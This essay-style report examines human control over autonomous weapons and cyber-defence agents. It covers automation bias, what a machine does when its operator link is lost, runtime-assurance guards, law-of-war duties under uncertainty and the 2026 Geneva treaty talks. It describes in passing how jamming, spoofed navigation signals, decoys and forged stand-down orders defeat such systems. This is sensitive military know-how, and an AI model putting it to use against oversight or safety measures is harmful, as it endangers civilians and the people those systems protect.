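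Displays that show uncertainty have a similar limit. In the West Point experiment, participants read in some rounds that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in others that it was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. Civilians changed theirs 11.7 and 11.4 percent of the time, so the label made almost no difference to them. A warning about reliability apparently helps people who know how to use it. The label also described the adviser only in general, whereas an officer needs to know how reliable the system is on the contact in question.

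Kahn and colleagues' *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (CSET) notes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends keeping designs consistent across upgrades. It also cites research in which the most effective designs made users check the machine's output independently. On the Vincennes, such a design might have shown the recorded altitude next to the reports of a dive.

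Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. But in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, everyone committed to an answer before hearing the robot's, with no time limit, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Making people answer first is therefore not enough when they are unsure of what they saw.

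### A second reviewer

Requiring two officers to approve each shot sounds like an obvious safeguard. Suppose each is wrong 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, and the ship fires only if both approve. The chance of firing on a given airliner drops from 10 percent to 1 percent, but the chance of wrongly holding fire against a bomber rises from 10 to 19 percent. With the costs used earlier, 100 for a wrong engagement and 40 for a wrong hold, the expected losses are:

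| Chance that the contact is an attacker | One officer | Two must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

The second approval reduces the expected loss for contacts below 0.71 and increases it for contacts above that. This is the same threshold at which firing becomes the better choice when the machine doesn't ask. These figures leave out the time the second approval takes. If both officers read the same wrong label on the same screen, their errors are not independent, and the second approval mostly adds delay.

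After the first shootdown in the 2003 war, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone had taken what Hawley calls a "second look". An officer later ordered the launchers readied, meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the order caused them to fire and bring down the US Navy F/A-18. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know the batteries were in that mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment.

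### Five seconds by law

ARI proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. ARI describes five seconds as the lower end of the range in which human judgement is possible, and concedes that people also need training, good displays and a command culture that expects them to question the machine.

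The proposed five-second minimum has weak support because it relies on the driving study. ARI also says that the crew who shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds, whereas the British board of inquiry put the time at about a minute. If the board is right, the crew had about twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired on a friendly aircraft. The rule would also be stronger if it applied to each target separately, because an officer who receives ten targets in a single five-second window has half a second for each.

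The exemption makes sense because a missile flying at 900 metres a second covers 4.5 kilometres in five seconds, and a crew under attack may not have time to wait. But the exemption probably covers most of the systems behind the known disasters, including the Patriot and Aegis. The rule would mainly restrain attacking weapons, for which waiting five seconds often does little harm. Even for those weapons, the delay helps only if an operator is connected. If a drone's radio link is jammed, its commander would have to obtain the waiver before launch or forgo the attack.

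## What the machine does when nobody answers

When an enemy jams a drone's radio link, the drone has only the instructions that people loaded before launch. A warship's defence system is in much the same position if no officer answers in time. Someone has to choose in advance what the agent will do in these cases, without knowing exactly what it will face.

In October 2017, a NATO research group held a workshop in Prague on software agents that defend military networks. Kott, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, reported the results, including a proposed order in which an agent should try to reach a decision:

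1. Match the situation against patterns learned before deployment.
2. If no match is good enough, run a learning algorithm on board, provided there is enough power and time.
3. Ask a human operator, provided the link works and an answer could arrive in time.
4. Search a few moves ahead for an action that is likely enough to serve the mission.
5. Enter a fail-safe state.

A separate check can reject the proposal from any step, and the agent then tries the next step. So if the agent cannot reach a person, it makes one more attempt to find an acceptable action before giving up.

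In its fail-safe state, an agent could do nothing, act on less confidence than usual, return home, shut down or self-destruct. Kott and colleagues conclude that no single action suits all cases, so people have to load one that fits the mission before each deployment. They had small drones and munitions in mind as well as network equipment. The sequence is an untested research proposal, but the conclusion about fail-safe states applies well to weapons.

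### Six fallbacks

Holding fire protects anyone the system may have misidentified but endangers the people it guards. An enemy can trigger this fallback by jamming the link just before attacking. Holding fire does have one advantage for the defender. Kott and colleagues imagine an enemy probing an area guarded by a group of robots, and point out that robots that do not respond keep their location secret.

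Loitering, or circling until the link returns, keeps the other options open while the fuel lasts. A drone that has 40 minutes of fuel and needs 25 to fly home can circle for 15 minutes, so an enemy who jams the link for 16 takes away the option of returning. While it circles, the drone flies a predictable path within reach of air defences, and the people below have an armed aircraft overhead that nobody controls.

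Returning to base preserves a drone and its weapons but leaves any troops who were relying on it without its support. The enemy may also follow the drone to find the launch site. A safe return depends on accurate navigation, which the enemy may disrupt. In December 2011, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed its link and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base. American officials blamed a malfunction.

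Self-destruction keeps technology out of enemy hands and prevents the machine from later attacking the wrong target. The danger depends on where it happens. The land-based version of the Phalanx fires shells that explode after a set time, so any that miss don't land intact on the houses below. A large aircraft is harder to dispose of. In September 2009, operators lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and the US Air Force shot it down before it could leave Afghan airspace. An enemy who learns what triggers self-destruction can destroy a fleet with a jammer. The workshop report mentions agents that would destroy themselves if anyone altered their rules, so an intruder who could change one rule could remove the whole defence.

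Continuing to attack the last target a human approved keeps the attack tied to a human decision. It is also the oldest of the six fallbacks. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, traces it to May 1943, when American aircraft began dropping torpedoes that homed in on the sound of German submarines. This fallback protects the mission and whoever the target was about to attack, but it endangers anyone who has come close to the target since the approval or who is now standing where the target was. The enemy can exploit it by using decoys or by moving the target into civilian traffic.

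Choosing a new target avoids wasting the weapon and may save people whom the new target would have attacked. But nobody has approved the new attack, and the enemy's countermeasures can influence which target the weapon chooses. During the Falklands War in 1982, twelve men died when Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. According to the usual account, the warships released clouds of metal strips that drew the missiles away, and the missiles then locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a requisitioned container ship with no such defence.

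People can also program several fallbacks in order. A drone might circle for ten minutes, then try to fly home, then dive into empty ground if it can't make it back. This is probably the best design for an attack drone over open country, because the earlier steps keep other options open. It does little for the ship, which has no time for a second step.

### Judgement exercised early

People use their judgement to set a weapon's limits before launch, and the weapon applies those limits later. In the American designs that CNAS describes, the weapon's software compares what its sensors detect with a library of approved targets and does not attack anything outside it. Limits on the size of the search area and the length of the search restrict the weapon further.

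How long such a judgement stays sound depends on how much the area can change. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, was anchored in deep water and listened for Soviet submarines. When it detected one, it released a homing torpedo without human approval. CNAS considers the risk of a wrong engagement extremely low, because the mine ignored surface ships, civilians had nothing at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. None of this was likely to change while the mine was in place.

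LOCAAS, a small flying weapon developed after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers, had to search places where people live and drive. It could fly out about 110 kilometres and search about 160 square kilometres. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of attacking the wrong target was too high, especially in larger or longer searches. A data link would have let an operator check each target, but it would have raised the price, and the enemy could have jammed it.

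The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which entered service in the early 1980s, flew towards the reported position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. If the flight took 30 minutes and the ship could sail at up to 55 kilometres an hour, the ship could be anywhere within 27.5 kilometres of its reported position, a circle of about 2,400 square kilometres. After an hour, the circle would cover about 9,500 square kilometres. Doubling the time quadruples the area and roughly quadruples the number of other ships the missile might find first.

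Even if the area stays the same, people can enter it. Suppose planners have confirmed that a valley is empty of civilians, and that each minute brings a 1 percent chance that some arrive. The chance that civilians have arrived is about 10 percent after 10 minutes and 45 percent after an hour, but the weapon still follows the instructions it had at launch. A shorter search reduces this risk but makes the weapon easier to evade, because a launcher crew who know that it searches for 30 minutes can stay under cover until the search ends.

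A target can also stop being legitimate without moving. A weapon that recognises tanks by their shape will still recognise a tank whose crew have climbed out with their hands up. The Harpy breaks off if a radar goes silent, so a radar crew can save themselves by switching it off. But if they surrender with the radar running, the weapon continues its attack. Designers could add surrender to the conditions that stop an attack. The software would then have to recognise surrender reliably from the air, and enemy soldiers would have a reason to fake it.

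Limits on where an agent can act are especially hard to enforce in software. Kott and colleagues assess an agent's risk by its impact, the damage it can do, and its reach, the range over which it can do it. They argue that an agent's reach should extend no further than the mission requires. As a warning, they cite Stuxnet, a computer worm built for one specific target, which escaped and spread to other systems. Its makers were more successful at limiting its damage than its spread.

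### The American rules

Under the American rule, a weapon must end an engagement that exceeds its limits or get further input from the operator. The rule has broadened since 2012, when the wording quoted by CNAS applied it to the time frame that commanders and operators intended. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) adds the geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints, which is useful for weapons that search. A weapon without a working link can't get operator input, so it must end the engagement to comply.

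The directive does not specify what ending an engagement involves. A gun can stop firing, but a missile in flight has to come down somewhere. Its designers still have to choose whether it self-destructs, dives into open ground or returns, and each option carries its own risks.

The 2012 directive had an explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles. If the communications link failed or degraded, the weapon could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. In terms of the six fallbacks, it could continue on the last approved target but could not choose a new one.

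The 2023 text has no such sentence. It lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures. It then explains that designers must make unintended engagements acceptably rare and limited without sacrificing the mission, but need not minimise the risk "by never engaging targets". This comes close to an official statement that holding fire by default also carries risk.

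Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new directive revised the old policy without radically changing it, and that is probably true of lost communications too. Under the 2023 definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone designed to pick its own target after losing its link would therefore count as autonomous, and would normally need approval from senior officials. The old rule on lost communications now follows largely from a definition, so a designer could more easily overlook it. The wording may change again, since CSIS notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

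Defensive weapons under human supervision raise a harder problem. The directive defines them by the operator's ability to step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It also allows such a weapon to be networked and placed some distance from the base it defends. If an enemy cuts the network, nobody can supervise the weapon. Switching it off would expose the base, but leaving it on would mean running it without the supervision that justified its exemption from senior review. The directive has no separate rule for this case, so the designers and the commander have to decide.

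### The last 500 metres in Ukraine

In Ukraine, jamming gave both armies a strong reason to let drones finish an attack without their pilots. A small attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio. The signal weakens as the drone drops behind trees and buildings, and jammers near the target often cut it. A drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target and flies at 25 metres a second still has 20 seconds to go. It will probably miss unless it has guidance software, which keeps it flying toward the last approved target.

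The best-known hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS report. Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the success rate from between 10 and 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent, and that one or two drones could now do what had taken eight or nine. These claims are roughly consistent, since a unit needs an average of about seven drones per hit at a 15 percent success rate and about 1.3 at 75 percent.

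The software plausibly raises the success rate, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The figures are estimates, with no published count of attacks and no comparison under equal conditions to support them. Units may give the more expensive drones to their best pilots or save them for easier targets, and companies that sell guidance modules benefit from high numbers. The starting point is also disputed. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London reported in February 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's pilot-guided attack drones failed to reach their targets, so 20 to 40 percent got through. Depending on which ends of these ranges are compared, the software multiplied the success rate by between less than two and eight. The figures are also more than a year old, and both jamming and guidance have changed since.

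A hit rate doesn't measure how often drones strike the wrong target. If a pilot marks a civilian's van by mistake and the drone strikes it, the strike still counts as a hit. The pilot also loses the chance to call off the attack in the last 20 seconds, when the view of the target is best. If smoke or trees hide the target, the tracking software can switch to a similar object, and the drone in effect selects a new target without anyone intending it to.

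Both sides also fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. Radio jammers have no effect on the fibre, so the pilot sees the target and stays in control until impact. The spool adds weight, and the fibre can snag or break. For short flights, the fibre is a better solution to lost contact than any fallback, because the pilot can still respond.

### When the intruder may control the link

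A cyber-defence agent may lose contact because an attacker is already inside the system, which is worse than jamming. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, assumes that malware has cut the link to the remote control centre or is faking it. A forged answer is more dangerous than silence, because an intruder can switch off the defence if the agent obeys any order to stand down.

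The agent's countermeasures, such as deleting software, may break the computer it is defending. Kott accepts that no design can remove this risk, and wants designers and users to weigh it against the loss if the agent does nothing. When there is too little time to compare plans, the agent instead uses simple rules that tie a condition directly to an action.

The balance depends on how long the silence is likely to last. Suppose an agent suspects that a server is infected. Disconnecting a healthy server ruins a task in progress, at a loss of 30, while an intruder on an infected one does harm of 2 a minute until a specialist responds. If p is the probability of infection and T the wait in minutes, the agent should disconnect the server when

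(1 − p) × 30 < p × 2T, which gives p > 30 / (30 + 2T)

The threshold is 0.75 for a five-minute wait and 0.33 for a half-hour wait, so the same evidence could justify waiting for a specialist down the corridor but disconnecting the server on a ship out of contact. This assumes that disconnecting a healthy server does all its harm at once. If the loss instead builds up at 3 a minute until the specialist reconnects the server, the expected harms of waiting and of disconnecting both grow in proportion to the wait, and the threshold stays at 0.6. A fixed confidence threshold therefore suits only the second kind of server.

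Kott argues that a person who intervenes while the agent is working would probably make things worse. Kott compares this person to a passenger in a self-driving car who has hardly driven since buying it, but grabs the wheel when a pedestrian steps out. Human reflexes are even less suited to cyberattacks, which involve more data and shorter events. Kott would instead have people set the agent's goals, choose its training examples and test it beforehand, then adjust its goals and constraints while it runs.

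This argument is persuasive for attacks that unfold in seconds, but it rests on an analogy rather than a comparison of supervised and unsupervised agents. Many intrusions last for days, which leaves plenty of time for a person to help. Kott also accepts that in exceptional cases the agent may have to contact a remote controller, enter a fail-safe mode or destroy itself, and that it needs a clear procedure for handing over to the remote centre if it can't defeat the malware.

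An agent with weaker powers can have a safer fallback. The Prague workshop sketched a simple agent called AGENTX, whose main job is to run decoy servers that attract intruders away from the real ones. While it waits for a reply to its call for help, it can start more decoys, which uses some computing power and hurts nobody. This limited role makes it safer but leaves most of the active defence to others.

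A fallback that suits one agent can fail when many agents share it. Kott, Thomas and colleagues give the example of network gateways that each learn to slow down when traffic from a single source suddenly surges. This is a reasonable response to an attack, but an emergency also produces a surge, and gateways that all follow this rule would slow the whole network just when people need it most. Kott and colleagues suggest giving agents varied logic, as people have, so they don't all fail in the same way. Variety also makes the group harder for both its own commanders and the enemy to predict.

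### A simple controller that can take over

Aviation engineers have a fallback called runtime assurance that works very well in flight. When a complex controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, is about to do something unsafe, a simple, thoroughly verified controller takes over.

The method needs a set of states S from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. Before each step, a monitor predicts the results of the action u that the complex controller proposes. If the next state f(x, u, d) is in S for every disturbance d in the model, the monitor lets the action through. Otherwise the simple controller acts, and it also keeps the system in S. A system that starts in S therefore never leaves it. This holds whatever the complex controller proposes, so engineers do not have to verify its software, which may be too complicated to verify.

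The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fielding on F-16 fighters in 2014, continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to fly into the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity and gives control back to the pilot.

Suppose an F-16 is diving at 200 metres a second, 30 degrees below the horizontal, losing 100 metres of height every second. The system pulls up at 5 g, and gravity offsets about 1 g of that, which leaves about 40 metres per second squared to bend the path upward. The aircraft then flies an arc with a radius of 200² / 40 = 1,000 metres and loses 1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 134 metres of height while levelling out. If it needs a second to roll upright first, it loses another 100 metres. With a safety margin of 50 metres, the system can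 leave the pilot in control until the aircraft is 284 metres above the ground, but must take over then, less than three seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground.

In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and the automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled his F-16 out of its dive before it hit the ground. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

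Several things make this possible. The system needs only a map and the aircraft's position and motion, and does not have to judge anyone's intentions. The ground does not react to what the aircraft does. A needless pull-up usually does no harm beyond interrupting a manoeuvre. Most importantly, the pull-up leaves the aircraft climbing away from the ground, and the pilot can then carry on or the system can pull up again.

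Engineers could build a similar guard around a weapon. A small verified program could block firing outside a set area, after a set time or near a hospital's coordinates. It would need only the weapon's position and the time, which are far easier to check than a target's identity, although an enemy could fake satellite-navigation signals to mislead it about position. Such a guard would make preset limits much more dependable, even if the targeting software were unreliable.

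The guard could not tell whether a target inside the limits was the right one. To do that, it would have to distinguish an airliner from a bomber, the same problem the complex software has, with the same radar data. The ship also has no equivalent of the pull-up, because the set S is empty once the deadline is close and the aircraft is still unidentified. The enemy, unlike terrain, can also exploit the guard, for example by parking a rocket launcher beside the hospital.

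Kott, Thomas and colleagues suggest a stricter separation for armed systems, in which the learning software has no physical access to the weapons and only a person or a conventional program can fire them. This would stop the learning software from firing by mistake. But if the person does not answer, the conventional program still has to either fire or hold fire.

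## What the law of war requires when the facts are uncertain

Anyone who programs an agent to decide whether to fire when no officer answers has to make sure its choice is lawful. The law of armed conflict regulates whom attackers may expose to risk and how much care they must take before attacking. It does not require them to be certain of their target or to keep every civilian out of danger. Most of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

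More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. Customary law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, and it contains similar rules on most of these points.

Article 49 defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so fire from a gun that only protects a ship still counts as an attack. The same article largely confines the detailed rules to warfare that may harm civilians on land. When a ship fires at an aircraft over open water, the protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" against civilian losses, but otherwise the law of war at sea and in the air applies. The rules below therefore apply most directly to weapons like the Harpy, and mainly by analogy to the warship.

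### Doubt about the target

Attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. When there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

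These presumptions make holding fire the legal default when an attacker cannot tell whether a target is civilian. They do not cover every object, since an attacker does not have to presume that a tank is in civilian use. The crew watching the unidentified aircraft do not know whether it is the kind of object that normally serves civilians, so it is unclear whether the wording of Article 52 would cover their doubt.

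If the slightest doubt triggered the presumption, almost no attack would be lawful. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment of the available information, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The US Defense Department went further in the 2016 edition of its *Law of War Manual* and denied that customary law contains such a presumption. Under a 2023 revision, American commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This rule may differ from the protocol's when a contact is 60 percent likely to be an attacker, because the information arguably indicates an attacker but considerable doubt remains.

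An agent applying these rules must determine whether an object fits its target profile, and whether objects that fit the profile are military objectives at that moment. Engineers can test the first, but ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the second depends on what makes the object a target. Tanks, military radars and warships are military objectives by nature, and this rarely changes between launch and strike. A civilian vehicle that an army has borrowed to carry soldiers is a military objective only while it carries them. A weapon that targets utility trucks because enemy soldiers use them may therefore strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

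Deciding whether a person may be attacked is harder still. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for himself, he keeps his protection from attack, but if he is helping the enemy, soldiers may attack him while he is doing it. An agent would have to infer his motive. Even the white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender while Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to talk.

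### Care that is feasible

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. States usually take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones.

The duty therefore shrinks when there is less time to act. A crew with 20 seconds left cannot look up a flight plan, so nobody could fairly blame them for not checking it. But the Vincennes crew could have read the altitude from a console in front of them even in their last minute. Automation can also raise the standard of care. If software can compare an aircraft's height, route and transponder code in one second, that comparison becomes feasible in almost any engagement, and a commander needs a reason to switch the software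 off.

Article 57 covers the choice of weapon. Suppose a unit has one drone with a working video link and another that searches for targets on its own, and either could destroy the same launcher at the same risk to the unit. If civilians may be nearby, the drone with the link seems to be the better choice under the article, because an operator can still call off the attack.

Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A pilot who sees children beside the target can turn away, but a weapon that detects only radar pulses cannot detect them, and if it has no link to an operator, nobody else will know they are there. On a narrow reading, attackers could meet this duty most easily by using a weapon that cannot detect civilians, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

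To carry out the duty itself, an agent would have to look for evidence against its earlier classification and stop the attack when it found enough. It is again unclear how much is enough. The word "apparent" suggests more than a faint doubt, so evidence that should have kept planners from starting an attack might not require the agent to stop it. But if the presumptions about doubt continue to apply until impact, they suggest that the agent must stop on that same evidence. Which reading applies could decide whether an interceptor already flying at a supposed bomber destroys the aircraft or turns away.

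### Civilians near a lawful target

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers judge this by what the attacker could foresee, regardless of what actually happened. Foreseeable indirect harm counts too, and the ICRC sets no limit on how late or how far away it may occur. For instance, before an agent shuts down a power station to disable an air-defence radar, its commander has to consider the effect on hospitals that use the same supply.

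An agent could estimate part of this. Given the blast radius, the time of day and a population map, software can calculate how many people are likely to be within reach of a warhead. The value of the target is harder to estimate because it depends on plans that can change. Destroying an enemy radar may be worth a great deal if bombers are due to fly past it tonight, but very little if their commander cancelled the raid at noon. A weapon already in the air can't take the cancellation into account unless someone sends it an update.

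Weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage is harder than estimating either. The treaty contains no formula for comparing civilian deaths with the value of destroying a radar, and military lawyers disagree about real cases. Programmers could set a limit, such as no more than two expected civilian deaths per radar, but they would then be making the legal judgement before anyone knew the radar's military value at the time of the attack.

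### When the attack begins

Most of these duties apply to "attacks", and it is disputed when an attack by an autonomous weapon system starts. It might start when a person switches the weapon on or when the weapon detects a target. The answer affects how much of the legal judgement people have to make in advance.

| Duty | What someone or something has to establish | Can people settle it before launch? |
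|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives | Whether the object is a tank, radar or similar | Mostly, if the sensors recognise the type reliably |
| Spare civilian vehicles | Whether soldiers are using the vehicle now | Rarely, because the use can end at any time |
| Spare the wounded and surrendering | What a gesture or posture means | No |
| Verify the target | Which checks fit into the time available | People can choose the checks, but the agent has to run them |
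| Avoid excessive civilian harm | Who is near the target and what hitting it is worth | Only where neither is likely to change |
| Cancel or suspend | Whether new evidence makes the attack unlawful | No, though people can choose what the agent looks for |

The ICRC argues that each target an autonomous weapon strikes counts as a separate attack, and that each attack begins when a person activates the weapon. It cites the rules on landmines, several of which apply from the moment soldiers lay the mine. Since people, not machines, have to apply the law, and nobody intervenes after activation, users must assess every strike the weapon might make across the whole area and time it searches.

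Suppose a weapon may find a rocket launcher at any of 20 places. Nineteen are empty fields, and the twentieth is beside a market where a strike would kill 20 people. If all the places are equally likely, the expected toll is one death. If a commander could lawfully accept up to five deaths for this launcher, the expected toll is within that limit, but a strike at the market would be unlawful. In the ICRC's view, the commander must exclude the market with preset limits or not launch. If the whole flight counted as a single attack, the commander could try to defend it by citing the expected toll. The ICRC's reading is better here because a low expected toll does not protect the people at the market.

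Taken literally, though, the demand that users "ensure" every possible strike is lawful is too strict. A weapon that is right 99 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of at least one wrong engagement in 20 strikes. No commander could rule that out, even by using a gun crew with the same error rate instead. Elsewhere, the ICRC softens the demand, asking users to account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes and to be "reasonably satisfied" that a strike will not be indiscriminate.

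### Bans or existing law

The ICRC wants a treaty with two bans, the first on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its main concern is machine learning whose workings operators cannot see, especially if the software keeps changing after activation. The ICRC argues that firing such a weapon is "tantamount to blind firing", which the law already forbids. It doubts that a commander could lawfully direct a complex swarm whose behaviour can be forecast only as a range of probabilities.

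People can predict any weapon's effects only as probabilities. Artillery shells scatter, but gunners can fire them lawfully because tests have measured how far they scatter around the aiming point. A learning system's errors may instead cluster on a type of object that nobody thought to include in the tests. That possibility is a strong argument against fielding untested software, but a weaker one against a system whose error rates in a given setting are well known.

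The second ban would cover weapons designed or used to attack people directly. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law, because a soldier who is a lawful target can be wounded and become protected within seconds. Using a swarm that kept striking wounded soldiers could amount to fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, which the law prohibits. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that police forces and armed groups might acquire these weapons. Better software could weaken the argument about wounded soldiers, but it would not address the concern about who else acquires the technology.

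The treaty would limit the targets, area and duration of use of all other autonomous weapons, and would require people to supervise them and be able to switch them off. According to ICRC campaign material, the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. Armies already use most of them only against objects such as missiles and radars, usually away from civilians and under supervision, so much of the treaty would write current practice into law. States did something similar in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely.

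In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed that the existing rules apply to autonomous weapons, and opponents of a treaty on these weapons do not dispute this. The United States largely prefers to let each government impose its own controls under those rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

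Some also think that a ban could lead to more unlawful killings, if Heller is right that machines will eventually follow the law better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a robot with no life of its own to protect can hold fire until it is surer of its target. This argument works well for a robot searching a house alone, but not for the ship's gun, which is there to protect the crew.

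Testing can partly settle whether machines do better than soldiers, but peacetime tests may overstate how well the machines perform. The ICRC points out that jamming, false signals and unexpected interactions with other weapons make these systems less reliable in war. Soldiers also perform worse in war, so both have to be compared under wartime conditions. If a weapon made half as many wrong engagements as soldiers, but nobody could predict or explain which ones, the ICRC would still ban it, while someone who cares only about the number of victims would use it. Predictability matters because commanders can keep a weapon away from places where they know it fails, and because an enemy can exploit failures that the weapon's users do not understand.

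### The talks in Geneva

States took this dispute to Geneva in 2026 with a draft already written. The July version of the expert group's report, as the ICRC described it, prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It set out practical measures for human judgement and control, and called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. The weapon's identification, selection and engagement of targets had to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The ICRC considered the draft a good enough basis for a treaty, but objected that it did not ban targeting people. The draft also no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature.

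The September session weakened the draft. American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. Removing the check matters most for planned strikes, when there is usually time for it. The check could have made little difference for a gun shooting at missiles.

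The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the drafting through the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the account is specific. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", though it no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

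Accounts differ on who was responsible. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, accused the Russians of stalling in bad faith but said the Americans were looking for a statement everyone could accept. These accounts are compatible if the Americans wanted an agreement without binding rules.

The number of states counted as supporting the treaty depends on the proposal they were backing. In October, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations, according to the ICRC statement quoted in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Only 50 joined an Irish-led call for a strict negotiating mandate, with 25 days of talks in 2027. Bot Mutiny lists France and Germany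 among the 50, but RBC-Ukraine places both among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement.

During the two-year mandate, the expert group can also recommend what legal force the instrument should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Under the convention's consensus rule, any party can block the result. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did. The United States and Russia never joined that ban, and they would probably stay out of this one too. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns in the opinion piece *A false choice risks undermining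 action on autonomous weapons* that the argument over a binding treaty could itself hold up progress.

### How much doubt is too much

A court would judge a commander by what a reasonable person would have concluded from the information available at the time, and would not require a percentage. A weapon that compares a score with a threshold does need a number, so somebody has to convert "substantial doubt" or "sufficient indicators" into one, such as 0.9. The protocol gives no guidance on choosing that number, and the wording "adequately predictable and reliable" would not have settled it either.

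The law sets a minimum for the firing threshold that does not depend on what the defenders stand to lose, but there is no agreed figure for it. In the ship example, the threshold fell to 0.2 when the loss from wrongly holding fire rose to 400. A crew following the expected-cost rule would then fire at a contact that was 75 percent likely to be an airliner. Under a presumption like that in Article 52, this would almost certainly be unlawful, however many sailors were aboard the ship, because an attacker may weigh civilian deaths against military advantage only if the target itself is lawful.

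Legally, an unknown error rate is worse than a small, known one. The ICRC considers it indiscriminate to activate a weapon without knowing whether objects other than enemy vehicles could trigger it. A commander with good test results might lawfully use a weapon that is wrong 5 percent of the time, but a commander with no test results could not lawfully use a more accurate one.

Suppose lawyers accept a threshold of 0.95, the scores are accurate, and a fleet of these weapons meets 200 contacts that each score exactly 0.95. If the weapons fire at all of them, about ten of the engagements will be wrong. An officer who approved each shot separately could defend every decision as reasonable. Whoever set the threshold for the whole fleet knew beforehand to expect about ten errors, without knowing which engagements they would be. The protocol's rules apply to one attack at a time, and none limits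 the total number of wrong engagements.

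## Whose lives should bear the risk

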